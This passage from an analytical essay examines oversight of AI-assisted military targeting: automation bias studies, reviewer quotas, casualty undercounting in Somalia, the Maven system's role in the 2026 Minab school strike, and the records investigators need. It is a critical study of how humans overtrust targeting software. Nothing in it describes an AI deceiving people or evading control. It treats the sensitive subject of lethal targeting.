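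These people may not have reasoned badly from what they believed. Suppose someone is right 72 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If they disagree, and their errors are independent, the chance that the person is right is only:

(0.72 × 0.20) ÷ (0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.80) ≈ 39%

Changing the answer would be sensible for participants who thought the robot competent. Their mistake was to think so without any evidence of its accuracy. In the second experiment, participants rated its ability at the task well above their own. The farmhouse adviser would make a similar mistake if she read 0.91 as the chance that the man was a courier, when the true chance for marked phones was about 10 per cent.

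Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real targeting, and none of their results come from trained military reviewers. Their percentages also cannot be compared directly with those from West Point, because the wrong advice there sometimes repeated the participant's own mistake. Judging again by the practice scores, the young civilians gave up a correct answer in roughly a third of the trials where the advice contradicted it. That is still well below Holbrook's figures, as one would expect if people rely more on advice they cannot check.

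Medical research supports this explanation. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed earlier experiments and found automation bias in tasks where the machine's answer was hard to verify, even when people were doing only one task. These were typically diagnostic tasks, which are more like judging whether a man is a courier than monitoring a dial.

People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as confused digits, about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, and only 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand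 the reporting rules to recognise. A targeting reviewer might notice two swapped digits in a phone number but miss a wrong definition of "operative", like the one that put civil defence workers on Lavender's list.

Even experts who can see the image themselves sometimes follow a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, as does deciding from drone video whether a man is carrying a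 rifle or a tool.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that many studies of AI advice found automation bias but others found little or none, and that studies disagree on whether subject experts are prone to it. So it is unclear whether an experienced targeting officer would do better than the people in most experiments.

### Why a reliable system gets less scrutiny

Improving a system reduces its errors but can make reviewers worse at catching those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people monitor highly reliable systems less closely, particularly when the system gives no explanation. In an experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable,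 but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

The reviewer's workload partly explains this. If 95 per cent of proposals are correct and each takes 20 minutes to check, she will find an error about once every six hours and 40 minutes, even if she misses none. If half are wrong, she will find one about every 40 minutes. After several days of confirming correct proposals, looking less closely will seem a reasonable way to save time. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi observed something similar with software that warns of prescribing errors. People using it spent a smaller share of their time looking at the information needed to check a prescription, and when the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors.

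A few early failures might keep reviewers alert, but the evidence conflicts. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, with no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's opinion of a system. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions first, but the experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how much of the fall in accuracy those ten caused.

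In targeting, a system can also seem reliable when it isn't, because reviewers may never hear about its mistakes. If they don't, a system that is right half the time will look much like one that is right 95 per cent of the time.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Teaching reviewers to distrust machines in general would also be dangerous. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with surface-to-air missiles, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had recorded the airliner climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending.

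Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. But the crew may not have distrusted the machine. People who expect an attack can misread a correct display or fail to look at it, and more trust in computers would not necessarily have prevented that. The case still shows that overriding a correct system can kill as many people as following a wrong one.

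The danger of rejecting a machine's output depends on what the output is. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a claim that a man is a courier, a courier escapes, but if she wrongly rejects a claim that an aircraft is an airliner, or that a building on the Maven Smart System's map is a hospital, civilians may die. She can therefore reasonably demand more evidence for a label that would permit a strike than for one that would stop it. The legal presumption that people are civilians in case of doubt has much the same effect.

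Scepticism is also more useful when the machine is wrong more often. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had expressed more negative views of AI a week earlier caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But the AI was wrong in four of the seven tables that counted. If it had been wrong in only one table in 20, the same scepticism might have made them less accurate than everyone else. A sceptic would probably do well with proposals from a classifier like SKYNET, where most marked phones were false alarms, and less well with a detector that is nearly always right.

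### Quotas, tempo, rank and blame

A reviewer who sees that a proposal is weak may still approve it. The intelligence source said that the army judged his unit's staff by how many targets they generated, which is a kind of quota. By that measure, an analyst who spends an hour showing that a family lives in a house has produced nothing, while the person who forwarded the proposal has produced one target, even if it is wrong, unless somebody later finds the mistake and subtracts it from the total.

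Paying people for accuracy may not be enough to counter this. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it had no clear effect. The sum was small and most people could not expect to win it, so a career reward might work better. But rewarding accuracy requires knowing which decisions were right, which is harder than counting targets.

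A fast pace limits how much a reviewer can check, and fatigue and other tasks may affect what she notices. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. Drone operations can combine all three. In the nine-country survey, participants followed advice more in the harder rounds, but these also hid more of the aircraft, so the time limit may not have been the reason. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found, contrary to the researchers' expectations, that interruptions and more complex tasks did not increase automation bias. The case against a fast pace is therefore more practical than psychological, because a reviewer with 45 seconds cannot telephone an informant's handler.

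Rank affects what happens after someone objects, because under the US manual the commander can generally go ahead anyway. By the time a proposal reaches the adviser, several people have already accepted it, perhaps including an officer who outranks her. If her only argument is that nobody has explained the score, she is questioning the judgment of experienced colleagues on the basis of doubt alone. None of the experiments included a superior who wanted a particular answer. In the drone simulation, people seem to have changed their minds mainly because they thought the robot competent, so an order or a senior officer's impatience would give them another reason to yield.

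It is harder to say who will be blamed if a refusal proves wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action with the same outcome. That should favour refusal, since a reviewer who lets a courier go has only failed to act. But military practice may reverse the effect. Several people share responsibility for an approved strike and can also blame the software, while a refusal may be recorded under one person's name. Her refusal will also be easy to find if the courier later attacks a convoy. If she approves a strike on the wrong man, the force may record him as an enemy killed in action, and then nobody will question her about it.

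Sometimes an organisation decides in advance how far its staff should trust an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for more trust than the algorithm's accuracy justifies, the fault lies with senior officers and not with the operator's psychology. In 2003, US Patriot air defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that track aircraft and distinguish friends from enemies, and partly to an established practice of leaving the systems on their automated settings. An operator who doubted the system would have had to go against her unit's routine as well as the system's output.

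### Measures that could help reviewers refuse

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that the remedies tested by then, including those meant to help people verify advice, had little success. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, were more hopeful. Their review of research, mainly in health care, lists as possible remedies training, holding users accountable, changing where advice appears on the screen and giving information instead of a recommendation. Showing how confident the system is seems less promising, since *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that this did not help people use advice more accurately in a task with simulated unmanned vehicles.

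The adviser might resist the score better if she recorded her own judgement before seeing it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before an AI gives its recommendation, or giving the recommendation only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. But their participants answered first and still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The cadets and young civilians also answered first, so neither experiment can show how much answering first helps. It probably helps most when a reviewer can return to good evidence after seeing the score.

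Hiding the score is also harder in targeting than in meal planning, because the adviser receives a folder only if the system has marked the phone. The agency could mix in folders about people with similar jobs and journeys whom the system had not marked. If the adviser called 60 per cent of the marked people probable couriers and 55 per cent of the others, her agreement with the system would add very little evidence. This test would take up reviewers' time and require the agency to examine people it had no reason to suspect, which is a serious drawback in itself.

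A command can also plant false proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays. There is some indirect evidence that such tests would make reviewers more careful. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, cites research in which people who had met a system's errors in training checked its later recommendations more. The early errors in Beck's experiment had no such effect, so planted proposals may need to be frequent, or reviewers may need to learn afterwards that they missed one.

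Even if planted proposals changed nobody's behaviour, they would give commands an estimate they otherwise lack of how often reviewers detect bad proposals. If reviewers reject 12 of 20 planted proposals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 39 to 78 per cent. If they reject 60 of 100, it narrows to about 50 to 69 per cent. To test whether reviewers examine the evidence, the planted proposals have to resemble the system's real mistakes, such as mistaking a lorry driver for a courier because of how he travels. An obvious error, such as coordinates in the sea, would only test whether reviewers are paying attention. The command would also need a reliable way to remove every planted proposal before anyone could act on it.

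Written reasons could make people think harder, but a command that asks for them only when someone refuses may get fewer refusals. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Their overall accuracy was no lower, and in the simple comparison it was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In targeting, however, accepting a wrong proposal and rejecting a correct one have different consequences. At Maven's pace, an officer who takes 45 seconds over each target could make nearly seven other decisions in the time needed to fill in a five-minute refusal form.

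The command could require reasons for approvals as well as rejections. To approve a target, the adviser might have to name one piece of evidence from outside the phone records, so those records alone would not be enough. A commander who went ahead despite her objection could also have to record why. This would spread the effort and the possible blame more evenly, though officers under pressure might soon copy the same sentence into every form. There is little direct evidence that written reasons improve decisions about targets.

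Tracking how often reviewers reject proposals is cheap but easy to misread. In an invented example, two units each review 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 20 | 90 |

Units A and B have the same rejection rate, but unit B does no better than if it rejected every tenth proposal without reading it. Planted proposals would show the difference, since unit A should reject about 40 of 50 and unit B about five. The rejection rate is more useful as a warning that reviewers have stopped examining what they approve. This has probably happened if the rate stays near zero after the army lowers a threshold, or drops when the daily number of targets doubles. The rate should not become a quota, because reviewers who had to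 reject 10 per cent could do so by refusing whichever proposals mattered least.

Planted proposals are also limited because whoever writes them must decide what counts as false. An army that regards civil defence workers as operatives would not plant a proposal to strike one as a test, and it would record an analyst's rejection of a real proposal to strike one as a mistake.

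## Finding errors after a strike

After a strike, a force has to decide whether it hit the right person or place, and it may have little new evidence. Suppose the commander in the farmhouse case ordered the drone to fire. The man is dead, his phone is destroyed and the drone has left. If nobody finds out who he was, the engineers can't learn whether the score of 0.91 was a mistake, and the system will give the same score to another lorry driver with the same habits.

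### How unknown people become enemies in the records

Leaked US figures on north-eastern Afghanistan, reported by The Intercept, show how a force can fail to see its errors. They cover five months of Operation Haymaker, a campaign of 2012 and early 2013. Of the 155 people killed, 136 (88 per cent) were not the intended targets. The other 19 were, and the recorded success rate of 70 per cent therefore implies about 27 operations, with an average of nearly six deaths in each.

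The 88 per cent figure covers only one campaign and is not an error rate for choosing targets. Between 12 and 100 per cent of the dead could have been enemies, and the records don't allow a narrower estimate because the military labelled all 136 "enemy killed in action".

A counting rule may partly explain this. *When official narratives on drone strikes become the sole reported truth*, a TRT World opinion piece, cites a 2012 New York Times report that the US government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as an enemy combatant until proven otherwise. It adds that US forces do this after every strike from Somalia to Afghanistan, but gives no source for that broader claim.

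Proving that a strike killed the wrong man usually takes someone who knew him, and the attacking force may have nobody in the area to ask. There may also be too little left of the body to identify. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that rescuers recovered more than 1,000 remains and body parts after the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, but it gives no source for the number. Parents and teachers in Minab knew which children had been at school that day, but when strangers to an area are killed in a car on a country road, there may be no one nearby who can name them.

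A hypothetical example shows how such a rule affects a scoring system. A force kills 100 men whom the system marked as couriers, and 60 of them were couriers. Investigators identify 30 of the dead, of whom 20 were couriers and 10 were not. The force records the 70 unidentified men as couriers too.

| | Couriers | Others | Recorded as couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Not identified | 40 | 30 | 70 |
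| Total | 60 | 40 | 90 |

The system's recorded accuracy is now 90 per cent, but its true accuracy is 60 per cent. If engineers use these records to retrain it, 30 of the 90 "couriers" it learns from will be men who were not couriers. The retrained system would then look for more people like them. It is not publicly known whether any force retrains its software on strike records in this way.

A system can also pass a test without anyone checking a single case, if its makers only count how many of the people it flags were already suspects. The NSA analysts did this when they counted how many of SKYNET's top 500 selectors were already under surveillance. A system tested this way scores higher for finding a man whom an agency wrongly listed years ago, but not for finding a real courier whom nobody suspected. The test is quick and easy, which is presumably why people use it, but it can't reveal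 a mistake that the model shares with the agency's existing list of suspects.

### Two counts of civilian deaths in Somalia

Outside groups try to fill the gap by recording casualties. They collect local news, photographs, social media posts and witness accounts, then compare them with the strikes that a military has announced. In Somalia, where US drones have carried out many of the strikes, US Africa Command has confirmed that it killed six civilians over all its years of operations. The monitoring group Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

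Neither number is a complete count. Airwars's upper figure includes reports it could not verify, and some deaths never make the news. The command's figure depends on how much proof it requires. A Guardian investigation found that drone strikes on the town of Jamaame on 15 November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. The investigation used witnesses, video and X-rays of the children's wounds. According to a weaker source, From the Trenches World Report's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*, the command reviewed the reports and decided that they did not meet its standard that US strikes "more likely than not" caused the harm. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, according to the same article.

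The "more likely than not" test can hide most of the harm when applied to a long list of incidents, though it may be fair for a single one. Suppose each of the 103 incidents has a 40 per cent chance of being real. The command would confirm none of them, although about 41 probably happened. To estimate the total, it would need to add up the probabilities instead of counting only the cases above 50 per cent. The test is also lopsided if the force counts unknown men as enemies by default, because a family then needs evidence to get a dead man reclassified, even though the force classified him without any.

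Nobody has shown that an algorithm helped choose the targets in Jamaame. The gap between the counts still matters for judging targeting software, because six confirmed deaths over many years are too few for anyone to tell whether a new system has made strikes safer or more dangerous.

### Whether Maven made the strikes in Somalia deadlier

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept jointly published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Project Maven's detectors arrived at the Baledogle airbase. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after that date, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is classified, so he could not compare strikes made with and without the software.

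The increase is poor evidence of Maven's effect, because so much else changed at about the same time. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 US strikes in Somalia during President Obama's eight years and 219 during President Trump's first four, a rise from six a year to about 55. If the risk to civilians per strike had stayed the same, yearly civilian deaths would have risen about ninefold even with no change in how staff found targets. Trump had taken office 11 months before Maven arrived, and in March 2017 he loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Shabibi reports that Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known US wars of the time.

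Dividing the deaths by the number of strikes would account for the rise in tempo but not for the looser rules, which could have made each strike riskier. Deaths per strike are also erratic, because in a year with 50 strikes, a single strike like Jamaame would raise the figure by 0.24.

A better comparison would include a country where the same president loosened the same rules but Maven had not arrived. With invented figures:

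| | Civilian deaths per strike before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, with Maven | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Another country, without Maven | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |

Most of the increase in Somalia would then have happened anyway, leaving 0.05 deaths per strike that Maven might explain. Even this estimate assumes that deaths per strike would have changed by the same amount in both countries without Maven, which is hard to defend for two different wars.

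Maven's arrival date is also an unreliable guide to when it was used. By Manson's account, the analysts at Baledogle disliked the first detectors and soon stopped using them, so Maven may have been on the base but hardly used in targeting during the early months after December 2017. A rise in deaths during those months would be weak evidence about the software's effect.

Shabibi's other finding is better supported. Supporters of Maven have argued that it would make targeting more accurate and protect civilians, but they have published no figures from Somalia to support this. His analysis can't rule out that the detectors prevented some deaths while commanders ordered many more strikes. The Pentagon could test that by using its existing records to compare strikes that Maven aided with similar strikes that it didn't.

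### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. As far as public accounts show, no drone took part in the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which other outlets credit to Bloomberg, puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156, which DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports an earlier figure from UN and Iranian officials of at least 168 dead, more than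 100 of them under 12. None of these reports explains the difference, though early counts often change as officials identify remains.

The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, found that the building was walled off from the compound at some point between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. At least one US analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database that targeting staff use. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

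Targeting staff relied on imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Imagery that old would date from around 2019, after the wall and the football pitch appeared, so if the dates are right, its age can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the picture was too coarse, or the people who checked it were looking for a military compound and thought they saw one.

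#### People, an old list and Maven

Critics blamed AI within days. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March, asking how far US forces had used AI in the strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a war crime. Albergotti (2026) mentions the letter in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, instead blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. The compound was a fixed target that they had probably listed long before the war, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

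Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. An internet search would have revealed the school, and Reuters found that a scan of Iranian business listings would have too. Reviewers who noticed something odd in the day or two before the strike would normally have asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had done so.

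Six months later, the Los Angeles Times carried a fuller account from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but said some staff at Central Command had also relied too much on the Maven Smart System. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. The school site was entered into Maven under its old label, along with other possible targets, and came out among those recommended for the first day. Work on the target list, which used to take hours, took several minutes.

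These two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain how the wrong label got onto the list, and the investigators explain why it stayed there until the strike. I would give the later account more weight on why the label stayed, since its sources had worked on the investigation, though they too are anonymous. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter said the feature had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many it had missed.

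The Pentagon had also cut back a human check on its targets. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, it set up teams to study the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake, but mapping the civilian buildings around a target was part of the team's job.

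#### The records that would settle it

The history of the database entry would show who classified the site, when, and whether anyone had confirmed the label since. Maven's logs would show whether "recommended" means that the software ranked the site highly or that it passed along a site a planner had picked by hand.

An investigator would also need a list of the data sources connected to Maven that week. If the list included neither the analyst's 2019 note nor a recent image, Maven could not have identified the school, and the fault was in expecting it to. If both were connected and the software did not use them, its part in the deaths would be larger. Requests for image comparisons, and any messages expressing doubt, would show whether a reviewer had tried to check.

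The Pentagon's investigators have presumably seen many of these records, but they have not published their findings. In July, lawmakers demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

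A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion. Officials involved say the investigation has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says it is continuing. The 30 days would not have to start while the Pentagon can maintain that position. The committee could also withhold the report from the public.

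In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not made every check it could have before treating the school as a military target, and called this worse than negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The mission's report is not binding. The duty to verify would be the same whether a clerk or a program labelled the target, so the mission could reach its conclusion without determining what Maven did.

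### Two journalists who went to court

People who think an algorithm has wrongly marked them as targets could try to find out before a strike. Ahmad Zaidan, whose phone the NSA's classifier had scored highly, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist reporting from rebel-held Syria, sued the US government in Washington in 2017. Each claimed that he was on a government list of people approved for killing and asked the court to order his removal.

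To sue in a US federal court, a claimant must have standing, which requires him to plausibly allege that the defendant has injured him or is about to. Zaidan's best evidence was the leaked SKYNET slide. In June 2018 the district judge, Rosemary Collyer, dismissed his claims, ruling that the slide showed the government was interested in him but not that he was on a kill list. Her reasoning was fair on the evidence, since no published document links a SKYNET score to a strike. But the evidence that he was on a kill list, if it existed, would have been the list itself, which was secret.

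Kareem had no such slide, but he said he had narrowly survived five air strikes in the summer of 2016, including one in which a drone fired a Hellfire missile. Collyer found this enough to let some of his claims continue. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. It argued that confirming or denying that it had targeted someone would help that person and others escape. In September 2019 Collyer accepted this argument and dismissed the case because she could not decide it without the withheld information.

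Kareem appealed, and in January 2021 the appeals court in Washington ended the case on standing, without ruling on the secrets. Several forces were bombing that part of Syria, including Syria's own and Russia's, and the judges did not think Kareem had plausibly shown that the attacks he survived were American attempts to kill him. Zaidan had evidence that a program had marked him, but none that he had been attacked. No court examined the algorithm or decided whether either man was on a list.

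The government's worry about tipping people off is reasonable when the person is a fighter. It is less reasonable when someone goes to court under his own name and offers to explain himself. A judge could in principle examine the listing in private, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing for the claimant, and order a correction without announcing the reasons. That would still help only people who suspect they are listed, and the men whose phones SKYNET marked had no way of knowing.

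### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks described this difficulty in *Predicting Enemies* (2018). She uses the phrase "double black box" for algorithms whose predictions are hard to explain, used inside secret military operations that outsiders can hardly oversee or contest. She was writing about the kind of software described here, which recommends whom to detain or target and leaves the decision to people, not about autonomous weapons.

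Secrecy and the complexity of the model both make errors hard to find, and removing one obstacle leaves the other in place. An inspector with every clearance could read the whole file on the farmhouse strike and still not learn why a forest of several hundred decision trees gave the phone a score of 0.91. An outside statistician might be able to test the forest in an afternoon, but she will never get access to it. Replacing the forest with three readable rules wouldn't help the dead man's family if the rules were classified.

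Deeks compares the military with American courts and police, which already used software to estimate how dangerous someone was or where crime would occur. Those tools are controversial, and some are opaque or rely on biased data. But a defendant usually knows that he is on trial, has a lawyer and can appeal. War is subject to less law and oversight, and she thought the military might hope to use its algorithms "unfettered and unseen".

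She thinks this would be a mistake for the military as well as for the people it targets. She proposes that the military be as open as it can about how, when and why it uses such algorithms, the legal basis for using them, and their shortcomings. She argues that this openness would improve the military's decisions and win public support. She also accepts that good algorithms might reduce human bias and process more of the relevant data than people can.

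The obvious objection to disclosure is that enemies would learn how to avoid detection. This is a serious concern with publishing the features of a courier model, since a courier who knew them could keep one SIM card. The concern is much weaker for a false alarm rate, the rule for how many independent sources a target needs, or the number of proposals that reviewers reject, because none of these would help a courier avoid detection. But a family would still not learn from them why a particular man died. That would require someone to open both boxes for his case.

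### What an investigator would need

Suppose relatives of the man in the farmhouse now say that he drove a lorry for a living, and an investigator with full clearance takes up the case. She would need records that the force made at the time:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the model that gave 0.91 is the one the engineers can test today |
| Inputs | The phone records the model used, and the list of couriers it had learned from |
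| Score and threshold | How far he was above the threshold, and whether anyone had recently lowered it |
| Other evidence | When the informant's report arrived, and whether it was independent of the list |
| Reviewer's actions | What the adviser opened, whom she called, and whether anyone overruled her |
| Time spent | How long each person had the proposal before passing it on |

With the first three she can run the old model again. If it returns 0.91, she has the right version and the right data. She might then find that the man's phone had switched back and forth between two masts all night, remove the false journeys this created, and get a score of 0.38. That is below the threshold of 0.60, so bad data put him on the list. If the score stays at 0.91 after the correction, the data were sound enough and the model can't tell lorry drivers from couriers, which is worse because it could put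 other lorry drivers on the list too.

This works only if the force has kept the version of the model it used, which is far from certain when engineers retrain models overnight, as Maven's did during the war in Ukraine. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the investigator needs the text the reviewer saw. Running the saved model 100 times would still be useful. If 30 of the 100 summaries called the man a probable courier, the reviewer had read a summary like those 30 and had no way to know that most would not have called him one.

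Once she knows why the system marked him, she still has to establish whether the marking led to his death. The informant had also reported him, and the commander might have ordered the strike on that report alone. She needs to know the order of events. If the informant's handler asked about the man only after the phone scored 0.91, the score started the case. If the report came first, the force may already have been following him.

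The last two records concern the people. At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, a file that contains only the approving officer's name is weak evidence of a review. A log showing that the adviser opened the video, rang the handler and waited for an answer is much better evidence. Logs of time are easier to misuse, because a folder can be open for 20 minutes while its reader is away. But if a 60-page folder was open for only 11 seconds, the log rules out that anyone read it.

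Reviewers may dislike being logged, and some would start clicking through every page just so the log shows they did. But a log would also protect an adviser who had objected, which matters if a refusal is easier to trace than a bad approval. Forces that already keep thousands of hours of drone video have little reason to object to the cost of storing logs. A more serious problem is that the force that ordered the strike also holds the records, so someone outside the chain of command would have to keep a copy that nobody could alter.

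Even a perfect set of records would leave out the fact the investigator most needs, the man's job. The software never had a reliable record of it, which is part of why it marked him. His employer and neighbours would know what he did, and groups such as Airwars collect accounts from people like them. But they can't see the score the software gave him, and the military may never have asked them. Somebody has to match the time and place of a reported death with the log of a particular strike, and then ask the haulage company what work he did.
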